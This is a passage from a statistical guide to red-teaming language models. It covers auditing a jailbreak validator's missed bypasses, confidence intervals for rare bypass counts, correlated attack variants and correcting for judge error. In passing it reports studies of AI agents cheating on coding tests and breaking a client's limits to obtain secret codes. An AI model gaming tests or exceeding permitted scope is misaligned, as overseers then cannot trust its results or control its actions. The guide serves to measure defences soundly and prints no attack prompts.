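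FAR.AI's reviewers read rejected responses as well as flagged ones, but their 24% miss rate is hard to apply elsewhere because they drew roughly equal numbers of each for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published counts imply that 188 of the 194 flagged responses and 58 of the 206 rejected ones were real jailbreaks. At those rates, recall would be about 77% in a campaign where the validator flags half of all responses, but about 28% in one where it flags a tenth.

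The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because a campaign with fewer flags would probably also have a smaller share of real jailbreaks among its rejected responses. But it shows why a miss rate from a balanced sample doesn't apply to a whole campaign until the two halves are weighted by their true sizes.

### Auditing the rejected pool

To estimate recall in its own campaign, the team can draw a random sample from the rejected pool, have people read it and scale the number of bypasses they find up to the whole pool. Lawyers have used this approach for years to check whether a search of a company's files has found the relevant documents. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to sample each segment of a collection, including the documents the search did not retrieve, and how to calculate a confidence interval for recall.

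Suppose the hypothetical team reads 200 of its 1,960 rejected attempts and finds two real bypasses. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 20 in the whole pool. With 36 confirmed bypasses among the flagged attempts, the estimated recall is

$$\frac{36}{36 + 1{,}960 \times \frac{2}{200}} \approx 65\%.$$

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two cases. The 95% Wilson interval for two in 200 runs from about 0.27% to 3.6%, which corresponds to between 5 and 70 missed bypasses in the pool. Recall could therefore be from about 34% to 87%.

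The interval for the share of misses is about three percentage points wide, while the one for recall is more than 50 points wide. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors of legal search software for confusing the two when they describe a random sample of 385 documents as having a "margin of error" of five points, as if that margin also applied to recall.

Even if the team read 200 attempts and found no bypasses, the upper limit would be about 1.9% of the pool, or 37 missed bypasses, so recall could still be as low as 49%. The next table shows how the worst case improves if the team reads more attempts, at two minutes each, and still finds none.

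| Rejected attempts read, with no bypass found | Reading time | Lowest recall within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours | 33% |
| 200 | 7 hours | 49% |
| 400 | 13 hours | 66% |
| 800 | 27 hours | 79% |

These figures are slightly pessimistic for the larger samples, because the formula doesn't account for how much of the pool the team has already read. Reading all 1,960 attempts would take about 65 hours and leave no sampling error, which may well be worth the time for an important system.

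An audit constrains recall less when the defence is strong. If the validator had found only five real bypasses instead of 36, a clean sample of 200 would be compatible with a recall of just 12%. The team could still usefully report that few of the attempts its validator rejected were bypasses, but not that the validator catches most bypasses.

### A real audit of 600 exclusions

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studied one class of bug in the programs that prepare AI models to run on computer chips, and audited the records its screening rejected. Language models screened 7,509 public records and excluded 6,729. People later confirmed 264 relevant bug reports among the remaining 780.

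To find out what the screening had missed, the researchers finalized their definitions and the models' decisions, then drew 600 of the excluded records at random. Two people independently read and labeled each record without seeing the models' verdicts. They could also consult linked discussions and code changes beyond the text of the original record. They agreed on 592 of the 600 records and discussed the other eight.

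The sample of exclusions contained four relevant reports. Scaled up to all 6,729 exclusions, this suggests about 45 missed reports and a recall of 264/(264 + 45), or 85.5%, with a 95% interval from 70.4% to 95.0%. The screening therefore missed an estimated one in seven relevant reports, even though more than 99% of the sampled exclusions were correct.

The researchers drew the sample in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one of the missed reports. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have found no misses. The second batch alone would have suggested about 100 misses and a recall of 72%. A team should therefore choose its sample size in advance, because it will be tempted to stop after a clean batch.

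Li and colleagues published their totals but not the list of sampled records or the individual labels, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but can't relabel the sample. A red team may have good reason to keep harmful transcripts private, but it could still publish a fingerprint of the sample list before the review and let a trusted outsider inspect the transcripts.

### Mistakes by the people doing the audit

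When real bypasses are rare, a few labelling mistakes can outnumber them. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of failed attempts as bypasses, they will report about two in a sample of 200, as many as the hypothetical team found, even if the validator missed none.

FAR.AI's first round of labels had this problem. Reviewers marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks that the validator had missed. When reviewers looked again, without seeing the earlier label or the validator's verdict, they judged that none of the five was a jailbreak. Across all models, the second review removed 16 of 74 apparent misses.

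A team should therefore have a second person check every apparent miss. But FAR.AI rechecked only the responses on which the reviewer and the validator disagreed, so rechecking could only increase the agreement between them. Nobody rechecked any jailbreak that both had overlooked. Also rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agreed would help find these.

Human reviewers also miss real problems. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on eight others, and in seven of those, one annotator had missed a real defect. Two readers per transcript are better than one, and the team can hide a few known bypasses in the sample to see how many the reviewers catch.

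If reviewers know that every transcript comes from the rejected pool, they may start to skim after the first hundred refusals. Mixing in some flagged attempts would keep them alert. Reviewers need logs and stored records as well as the text of the reply, just as they do when confirming flagged attempts.

### Why planted bypasses give a different answer

Estimating recall with a calibration suite takes much less work. Suppose the team runs 50 known bypasses through the validator and it catches 40, for a recall of 80% and a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. This interval is less than half as wide as the one from the audit, although the team tested only a quarter as many cases. It is narrower because every case in the suite is a real bypass, while about 99 in 100 of the audited attempts were failures, which don't directly help measure recall.

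But the narrow interval applies only to bypasses like the ones the team planted, which are probably less varied than those the attack generator finds. The audit's estimate is less precise, but it comes from the campaign's own attempts.

The two results are compatible, because 80% lies within the audit's range of 34% to 87%. If the audit had found ten bypasses instead of two in its sample of 200, the estimates would have been about 98 missed bypasses and a recall of 27%, and the planted cases would clearly have been too easy. The team could then add the ten to its calibration suite, since they are the best available examples of what the validator misses.

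### Reading more where misses are likely

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on obvious refusals. *Stratified sampling* reduces this by dividing the rejected pool into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. The validator's score is a natural way to divide the pool, since an attempt that narrowly missed the pass mark is more likely to be a bypass than one that scored zero. Other options include the type of attack, the verdict of a different judge, and any written comments, such as those Zhang and colleagues' gate did not use.

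Suppose a second judge calls 160 of the 1,960 rejected attempts suspicious. The team reads all 160 and finds 15 bypasses. It also reads a random 200 of the other 1,800 and finds one. Each attempt in the second group stands for nine, so the estimate is

$$15 + 1 \times \frac{1{,}800}{200} = 24$$

missed bypasses, and recall is 36/(36 + 24), or 60%.

Without the weights, the team would apply the rate of 16 bypasses in 360 attempts to the whole pool and conclude that the validator had missed about 87 bypasses. The estimated recall would be 29%, which is too low because the team deliberately read the most suspicious attempts.

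Even after reading every suspicious attempt, the team still needs to sample the others. The single bypass found in the larger group accounts for nine of the 24 estimated misses, but the interval for that group runs from 2 to 50 misses, so overall recall could be between about 36% and 68%. If the team had read only the 160 suspicious attempts, it could not have detected bypasses that both judges had missed, and there could be quite a few of those because judges share blind spots.

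Stratifying by type of attack helps the audit catch bypasses that used rare methods. If only 20 of the rejected attempts used a particular method, a random sample of 200 from the whole pool would include about two of them, and the audit might find none of that method's successes even if the validator had missed them all. With stratification, an auditor can read all 20, which takes 40 minutes.

Bypasses found in an audit also raise the lower bound, because people have confirmed them. Two more would bring the campaign's total from 36 to 38. The stratified audit would bring it to 52, raising the rate from 1.8% to 2.6% of scored attempts. That total doesn't include any estimate of undetected bypasses in the attempts nobody has read.

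## Putting a Wilson interval on a small count

Most readers want to know how often the same attack generator would succeed if it kept going, and a small count of confirmed bypasses gives only a rough estimate of that. Suppose one family of attacks in the hypothetical campaign, such as role-play prompts, accounts for 200 of the 2,000 scored attempts and three of the 36 confirmed bypasses. The observed rate is 1.5%, but the team could by chance have seen one bypass or six.

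The Wilson interval for three bypasses in 200 attempts runs from 0.5% to 4.3%. It is a good default for small counts, but two weaknesses matter to a red team. Its lower limit can be too high when there are only a few bypasses, and it assumes that the attempts are independent.

### Finding the rates that fit the count

The Wilson interval contains every rate that the count doesn't rule out. Let $p$ be the long-run rate of confirmed bypasses for this family, $n$ the number of scored attempts, $x$ the number of confirmed bypasses and $\hat{p} = x/n$ the observed rate. If the attempts are independent, $\hat{p}$ varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The *score test* rejects a candidate value of $p$ if $\hat{p}$ is more than $z$ of these standard deviations from it. For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96, because a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations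 of its mean 95% of the time.

At a candidate rate of 4%, the team would expect eight bypasses in 200 attempts, and the observed rate would have a standard deviation of 1.39 percentage points. The observed 1.5% is 2.5 points lower, or 1.8 standard deviations, so the test does not reject 4%. At a candidate rate of 5%, the gap is 2.3 standard deviations, and the test rejects it.

Collecting all the surviving rates is called *inverting* the test. The interval ends where the gap is exactly $z$ standard deviations:

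$$(\hat{p}-p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the limits of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

The method apparently originated with Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, a paper of four pages.

For three bypasses in 200 attempts, $z^2$ is 3.84, so the centre of the interval is

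$$\frac{3 + 1.92}{200 + 3.84} = \frac{4.92}{203.84} = 2.4\%.$$

The expression under the square root is $3 \times 197/200 + 0.96 = 3.92$. Its square root is 1.98, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.88. The limits are therefore

$$\frac{4.92 - 3.88}{203.84} = 0.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4.92 + 3.88}{203.84} = 4.3\%.$$

The centre of the interval is the rate the team would get if it added 1.92 imaginary bypasses and 1.92 imaginary failures to its data. This shifts the interval upwards, so it extends 2.8 percentage points above the observed rate but only 1.0 below it. For the whole campaign, with 36 confirmed bypasses in 2,000 attempts, the additions have little effect and the interval runs from 1.3% to 2.5%.

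Intervals from typical jailbreak tests are wide. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares attacks on models that take images as well as text, with 100 cases per model. An attack that succeeded in 9% of cases has a Wilson interval from 4.8% to 16.2%. Intervals of this size are narrow enough to separate the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where one of the paper's new methods reached 64% (54.2% to 72.7%) and the better of two existing methods reached 20% (13.3% to 28.9%). On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best new method reached 85% and an existing one 84%. The interval around the 85% runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, so the one-point lead is almost no evidence of which attack is better.

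### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach a simpler formula, often called the Wald interval:

$$\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For three in 200, the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from −0.2% to 3.2%. A team could replace the impossible negative limit with zero, but the upper limit is a more serious problem.

The textbook formula calculates the standard deviation from the observed rate instead of the candidate rate. When a team sees few bypasses by luck, the formula also underestimates how much the count could vary by chance. For the candidate rate of 4%, it uses a standard deviation of 0.86 points instead of 1.39, so the gap between the observed rate and 4% becomes 2.9 standard deviations and the formula wrongly excludes a plausible rate. With no bypasses at all, the standard deviation is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Computer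 Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which covers tests of agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval partly for this reason.

A larger sample doesn't reliably fix the problem. An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated campaigns in which it would contain the true rate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, the textbook interval's coverage drops from 94.5% with 591 attempts to 79.2% with 592.

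The drop comes from campaigns with exactly one success, for which the interval's upper limit is about $2.96/n$. That limit falls from just above 0.5% at 591 attempts to just below it at 592. About 15% of campaigns of this size would have exactly one success, and with the extra attempt, all of their intervals miss the true rate.

Textbooks often advise using the formula only when the expected number of successes is at least five or ten. The team can't check this because it doesn't know the true rate. Brown and colleagues also found that even when the expected number is at least five, the textbook interval's coverage can fall to 87%, compared with 93.6% for Wilson's.

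The choice of formula matters much less for rates near 50% than when a defence works well and bypasses are rare. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that widely used jailbreak datasets typically contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and give the example of 75 successes in 150. The exact interval they use runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and the Wilson interval runs from 42.1% to 57.9%.

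### When nobody found a bypass

Suppose another attack family had no confirmed bypasses in 200 attempts. With $\hat{p} = 0$, the equation for the limits becomes $p^2 = z^2p(1-p)/n$. One solution is zero, and dividing by $p$ gives the other:

$$p = \frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{203.84} = 1.9\%.$$

The family's long-run rate of confirmed bypasses could therefore plausibly be as high as 1.9%. With 20 attempts, the upper limit would be 16%, so a reported rate of 0% means little without the number of attempts.

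When no bypasses are seen in $n$ attempts, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit at $3/n$, or 1.5% for 200 attempts. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no bypasses is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives approximately $p = 3/n$. This is a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, and solving $(1-p)^{200} = 0.025$ gives an exact limit of 1.8%, close to Wilson's.

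The Wilson limit and the rule-of-three limit are easy to mix up. Kwon found no errors in 178 reports and gives 2.1% as the rule-of-three limit, but 2.1% is the Wilson limit and the rule of three gives 1.7%.

The denominator also has to be right. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tests a checker for AI agents on deliberately altered programs, and the checker accepted none of the defective ones. An earlier version of the paper divided by all 271 altered programs and reported an upper limit of 1.4%. But 62 of the alterations were harmless, so only 209 programs could have been wrongly accepted, and the correct limit is 1.8%. A red team would make a similar mistake by including unscoreable attempts in $n$. If 50 of its 200 attempts had no verdict and none of the others succeeded, the upper limit for the scored attempts would be 2.5%, not 1.9%.

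The table compares four methods on the two attack families.

| Method | 3 bypasses in 200 | 0 bypasses in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.3% to 4.6% | −0.4% to 2.3% |
| Wilson | 0.5% to 4.3% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.3% to 4.3% | 0% to 1.8% |

The Agresti–Coull method adds two successes and two failures to the data, then applies the textbook formula. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples of 40 or more because it is easy to remember and performs about as well as Wilson's. But in a comment published with that paper, Agresti and Coull prefer Wilson's interval for practical work and their own for teaching. Wilson's also seems the better choice for red teaming, because software does the arithmetic and the Agresti–Coull lower bound can be negative.

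### Where Wilson's lower limit is too high

The Wilson interval's coverage is worst when the true rate is so low that the team would usually see no bypasses. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is just below $0.18/n$.

Suppose the true rate for a family of 200 attempts is 0.085%. There is an 84% chance of no bypasses, in which case the interval runs from 0% to 1.9% and contains the true rate. In the other 16% of campaigns, the team finds at least one bypass. Wilson's lower limit for one bypass in 200 is 0.088%, so the interval lies entirely above the true rate.

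In all of these failures, the lower limit is too high, which is the worst kind of error for a team that wants to say "at least". The team would expect a 95% interval to be wrong in that direction about 2.5% of the time, but this one is wrong 16% of the time.

The problem shrinks slowly as the count grows. The last column below gives the chance that Wilson's lower limit is too high when the true rate is just below the limit in that row.

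| Confirmed bypasses in 200 | Wilson lower limit | Exact lower limit | Chance that Wilson's limit is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.12% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 0.31% | 8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 5% |

These are the least favourable true rates, and coverage is better at most others. When the expected number of bypasses is at least one, coverage in large samples stays at about 92% or more.

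A report that breaks its results down by attack family may contain many rows with a count of one. In a campaign with 50 families, each with 200 attempts and a true bypass rate of 0.085%, about eight families would have at least one bypass. The Wilson lower limit would be above the true rate for all eight, while a reader would expect about one such error in 50 intervals.

A 95% Wilson interval can have coverage well below 95% when runs are few and successes are rare. With three runs and a true success rate of 6%, the interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* nevertheless recommends Wilson's interval even for three runs of an agent, because its coverage stays close to 95%. An interval from so few runs is also too wide to be of much practical use, since three failures in three runs give an upper limit of 56% on the success rate.

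Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower limit for the smallest counts. For a 95% interval, the new limits are $0.051/n$ for one success, $0.355/n$ for two and $0.818/n$ for three. For 200 attempts, these are 0.03%, 0.18% and 0.41%. The correction works, but few software packages offer it, so a team that needs a reliable lower limit may as well use the exact method.

### Exact and one-sided limits

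The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses the exact probabilities of each count instead of a normal approximation. Its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of bypasses in a repeat of the campaign. At the lower limit, a count as high as the team's would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. For three in 200, that rate is 0.31%. At Wilson's lower limit of 0.51%, three or more bypasses would occur 8% of the time, which is not rare enough to rule the rate out.

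If the attempts are independent, the exact interval's coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. Coverage is usually higher because counts are whole numbers, so the method often can't match 95% exactly and goes above it instead. This makes the interval longer than necessary on average, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length and for the larger sample needed to offset it. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level.

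A team that publishes a floor should insist on this, because "at least 0.5%" is a stronger claim than "probably about 1.5%". The exact method lowers the floor only slightly. In the example, the floor falls from 0.51% to 0.31% and the upper limit stays at 4.3%. For the whole campaign, the floor falls from 1.30% to 1.26%. A reasonable policy is to use exact lower limits for counts below about ten and either method for larger ones.

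Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) similarly use both methods in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They report Wilson intervals for the rates they measured when testing jailbreak defences, but use the exact bound for defences whose mathematical guarantee depends on a majority vote among altered copies of a prompt. If all $N$ copies agree, the lower limit on the long-run share of copies that would vote that way is $0.025^{1/N}$. This exceeds one half only when $N$ is at least six, so five unanimous votes are too few to certify a majority.

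If the team wants to report only a lower bound, it can use a *one-sided* limit, which puts all of the 5% chance of error at the lower end. For three in 200, the exact one-sided limit is 0.41%, while the lower end of the exact two-sided interval is 0.31%. The team should choose between them before it sees the count and say which it used, because both are labelled "95%".

Wilson's formula is a poor choice for a one-sided lower bound from a small count. With $z = 1.645$, the value for a one-sided 95% limit, it gives a lower bound of 0.60%. If the true rate were just below that, the team would see three or more bypasses 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Cai (2005), in *One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions*, found that one-sided limits from the score test can have coverage well below the stated level.

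When bypasses are rare, Wilson's lower limit tends to be too high and its upper limit slightly too cautious, because the count's distribution is skewed. The count can't fall far below its average but can rise well above it, while the normal approximation is symmetric. The two errors partly cancel in a two-sided interval, but a one-sided limit has only one of them. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) gives skewness as the reason why good one-sided intervals can be harder to construct than two-sided ones.

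### Attempts that succeed or fail together

All these formulas treat attempts as independent, but attempts from an attack generator often aren't. A generator may start from a few *seed attacks* and rewrite each one many times. If the idea behind a seed works, many of its variants will work too, so 200 such attempts contain less information than 200 unrelated ones.

Suppose the 200 role-play attempts are 20 seed attacks with ten variants each. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same seed. It is zero if they are unrelated and one if they always succeed or fail together. With $m$ variants per seed, the variance of the observed rate is

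$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The first part is the variance for independent attempts. The part in brackets, called the *design effect*, comes from adding up the correlations, since each variant is correlated with the $m-1$ others from its seed. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

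$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and the 200 attempts are worth about 36. To get an approximate interval, the team can keep the observed rate of 1.5% and use the effective sample size in Wilson's formula:

| Correlation between variants | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.5% to 4.3% |
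| 0.1 | 105 | 0.4% to 6.1% |
| 0.22 | 67 | 0.3% to 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.2% to 12% |

More variants of the same seeds would barely narrow the interval. If the team made 100 variants of each seed instead of ten, it would have 2,000 attempts, but at a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample size would rise only from 36 to 40. With 200 different seeds and one variant of each, the effective sample size would be 200. A team that wants a narrower interval should therefore spend its budget on new seeds.

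Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, and three bypasses are too few to estimate it well, but the team can check which seeds they came from. If they came from three different seeds, a standard estimate of $\rho$ is about zero. If all three came from one seed, the estimate is about 0.22, and the upper limit nearly doubles, from 4.3% to 8.0%. A report should give the number of seeds that produced bypasses, because readers can't work it out from the total.

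Several recent papers treat repeated measurements as independent when calculating Wilson intervals. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how chance affects jailbreak results, ran 1,000 prompts five times each and used 5,000 as the sample size. If outcomes for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 1,667 and the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide. At a success rate of 50%, the margin would grow only from 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points, because the study used so many different prompts.

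Dependence between records could matter more for Pratap and colleagues, who say that their significance tests treat prompts as independent. They tested a defence that deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains, using three deletion lengths on the same prompts. Across the three lengths, they report that the defence missed 91 jailbreaks in 283 cases, or 32%, with a Wilson interval from 27.0% to 37.8%. The overall attack success rate was the same at each length, which suggests that the three records for each prompt were nearly identical. If they were exact copies, the effective sample size would be about 94 and the interval would run from about 24% to 42%.

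The most extreme case is *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026), which removed a keyword filter from in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured how often the model itself refused attacks. A program that searched for refusal phrases found none in any of five attack categories, and the Wilson upper limits on the refusal rate were all below 5%. But the smallest category had only three original attacks. Five paraphrases of each, and five runs of every version, turned these into about 90 results, which gave an upper limit of 4%. If results from the same original attack always agreed, the effective sample size would be three and the limit would be 56%. The right limit is somewhere between the two, and readers can't work it out from the published interval.

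The team could instead *bootstrap* over seeds. It draws 20 seeds at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and includes all ten variants each time a seed is drawn. It calculates the bypass rate, repeats the process 1,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the rates as its interval. Variants of a seed stay together, so the team doesn't need to estimate $\rho$. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on a system for governing coding agents, resamples whole clusters this way and also reports a Wilson interval for the pooled attempts.

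The bootstrap works badly when bypasses are rare. If all three came from one seed, the interval would run from 0% to 4.5%, because that seed would seldom appear more than three times in a draw. That upper limit is well below the 8.0% from the effective sample size. With no bypasses, every draw contains zero bypasses and the interval has zero width, as the textbook interval does. *Cortex* warns that a zero-width interval is not evidence of certainty. The bootstrap therefore better suits a campaign with dozens of seeds and bypasses on many of them.

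A second alternative is to give each seed a single verdict, such as whether any of its variants worked, and apply Wilson's formula to the seeds. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* does this in its audit of AI agents that pass coding tests by cheating, counting a task once if any passing attempt on it involved cheating. One model cheated on 4 of 36 tasks, which gives an interval from 4.4% to 25%, and another on none of 96, which gives an upper limit of 3.8%. These intervals don't depend on how similar the repeated attempts were, although related tasks could still be correlated.

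Counting seeds instead of tries measures a different quantity. If the three role-play bypasses came from one seed, the rate would be 1 in 20, with an interval from 0.9% to 24%, and it would describe how often a seed produces at least one bypass in ten tries. *Cortex* similarly treats the whole sequence of tries in an adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget.

Ignoring correlation between attempts can make a chance difference look like a finding, as it nearly did in Kwon's code-review study. For a single bypass count, ignoring it makes the lower bound too high. Accounting for a correlation of 0.5 reduces the approximate lower bound for three bypasses in 200 attempts from 0.5% to 0.2%. This is a larger change than switching from Wilson's formula to the exact one, so a team with clustered attempts should deal with the clustering before choosing a formula.

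### What the interval leaves out

The Wilson interval doesn't account for bypasses the validator missed, so the true rate could be higher than the interval's upper limit, both for the role-play family (4.3%) and for the whole campaign. An interval for a rate corrected for missed bypasses also has to include the uncertainty in the validator's recall, and will usually be wider.

Maiorano's study shows how misleading a narrow interval can be. The phrase matcher found no refusals, with upper limits below 5%. But when Maiorano rewrote some of the attacks with another method and had a language model judge the responses, the judge reported refusals in 56% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. The two results involve different versions of the attacks, and the judge was the same model as the target, so the phrase matcher may not explain the whole gap. Maiorano thinks many refusals used wording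 the matcher didn't recognise. Missed refusals make a defence look weaker than it is, the opposite effect of missed bypasses, but no interval based on the matcher's verdicts could have revealed them.

The interval also applies only to attempts made in the same way. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* notes that its Wilson intervals do not measure how much the results would vary across different sets of test cases. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings, such as different versions of the template that formats the conversation, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. An interval computed from one configuration does not cover that variation.

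The formulas assume that the team fixed the number of attempts in advance. If it recalculates the interval after every batch and stops when the result looks good, each look adds another chance of error, and coverage falls below 95%. *Bounded Loops* uses Wilson's limit for a fixed set of tests and an *anytime-valid* sequence of intervals for a log that grows while people inspect it. All the intervals in such a sequence must contain the true rate simultaneously with 95% probability, so they are wider than Wilson's for the same data. The hypothetical team doesn't need such a sequence because it fixed its attempts before the run, but a team that monitors a deployed system every week would need one.

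## Correcting the count for validator error

The hypothetical team has confirmed bypasses in 1.8% of its scored attempts, and its audit showed that the validator missed others. The team can publish 1.8% as a lower bound, or it can estimate the true rate by correcting for the validator's errors. Several statistical methods for this correction work well when bypasses are fairly common and the validator's error rates are well known. When a team tests a strong defence, however, bypasses are often rare and the error rates uncertain.

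### Whether to estimate at all

The main argument for estimating the true rate is that most readers need a likely number, which a floor doesn't give them. A company that wants to know how many attacks will get through next month can't tell from a floor of 1.8% whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. Floors are also hard to compare. If two defences each let through 4% of attacks, but the validator catches 90% of the bypasses on one and 45% on the other, their floors would be 3.6% and 1.8%. A team could even make its defence look better by choosing a validator that misses more bypasses.

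*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues for correction with the extreme example of a judge that approves every response, which gives a score of 100% whatever the true score is. It recommends using a calibration set with human labels to remove the bias and calculate an interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody should trust statistics based only on uncorrected judge scores. In its tests, replacing some of the judge's scores with human labels didn't solve the problem, because the remaining scores were still biased.

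The argument for publishing only a lower bound is that it needs no assumptions about bypasses nobody has seen, and sceptics can inspect the transcript of each bypass counted. A corrected estimate also depends on the calibration data. If those data don't resemble the campaign, the estimate may be further from the truth than the raw count.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents probing a client's systems stay within the client's limits. In each task, the agent can obtain a secret code only by breaking those limits, so submitting the code proves a violation. This check proved violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. A language-model judge then read the remaining runs, which raised the rates to between 13% and 66%. The paper reports both the proven rate, as a lower bound, and the combined estimate. It uses figures adjusted for the judge's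 error rates only to test the results' sensitivity. In a blinded audit, the judge missed none of 36 violations but flagged some acceptable runs, so the combined estimate may be slightly too high.

A team can report an estimate alongside the lower bound if it can make the estimate good enough to be worth publishing.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the best-known correction in 1978, for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the equation for the flagged rate $r$ given earlier, where $\alpha$ is the true rate, $\eta$ the validator's recall and $\phi$ its false positive rate:

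$$r = \eta\alpha + \phi(1-\alpha) = \phi + (\eta-\phi)\alpha.$$

If there were no bypasses, the validator would still flag a share $\phi$ of attempts. Each percentage point of real bypasses then adds $\eta-\phi$ points. To get back to the true rate, the team subtracts $\phi$ and divides by $\eta-\phi$:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{r-\phi}{\eta-\phi}.$$

Papers often write this formula in terms of sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is $1-\phi$. The numerator is then $r + \text{specificity} - 1$ and the denominator is $\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$.

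Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, applied the correction to a survey of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an AI agent. Their scanner flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills as vulnerable. To measure its errors, two security researchers labelled a sample of 200 skills from the same collection, which nobody had used to develop the scanner's rules. The scanner caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones, for a sensitivity of 82.5%, and correctly passed 129 of the 137 safe ones, for a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected rate is

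$$\frac{0.261 + 0.942 - 1}{0.825 + 0.942 - 1} = \frac{0.203}{0.767} = 26.5\%.$$

The correction barely changes the result because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If 265 of 1,000 skills were vulnerable, the scanner would miss about 46 of them and falsely flag about 43 of the 735 safe ones. The scanner is much less likely to flag a safe skill than to miss a vulnerable one, but there are almost three times as many safe skills. At these error rates, the errors would cancel exactly if about 25% of skills were vulnerable. If only 2% were vulnerable, the scanner would flag 7.3% of all skills.

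The correction widens the uncertainty. Sampling error alone would leave the flagged rate uncertain by about half a percentage point, because the survey was so large, but the error rates used in the correction come from only 200 labelled skills. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2% for the corrected rate, although the formula they describe produces a wider one, from about 21.5% to 31.4%. Labelling a few hundred more skills would narrow the interval, but scanning another 30,000 would hardly change it.

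The correction moves the estimate further when one kind of error clearly outweighs the other. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) studies an attack on a model that accepts speech. The judge scored 76.7% of 520 attacked responses as jailbreaks. Among 120 responses that a person labelled, the judge missed 13 of 99 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged two of 21 failed attacks. The corrected success rate is about 87%, with an approximate range of 83% to 95%. Most of the attacks worked, so there were many jailbreaks to miss and few failed attacks to flag by mistake.

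Intervals can become too wide to use after this correction. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) use the same correction in *AuAu* to measure authoritarian attitudes in language models. Machine-learning researchers also call it the *adjusted count*. They recalculate the result many times with resampled human labels so their intervals include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. On one test, the estimate for EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with an interval from 33.0% to 100%.

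### What happens when the validator flags very little

The hypothetical validator flagged 2.0% of scored attempts. If the team assumes a recall of 80% and no false positives, the corrected rate is 2.0%/0.8, or 2.5%. The next table changes only the assumed false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected bypass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0% |
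| 3.7% | −2.2% |

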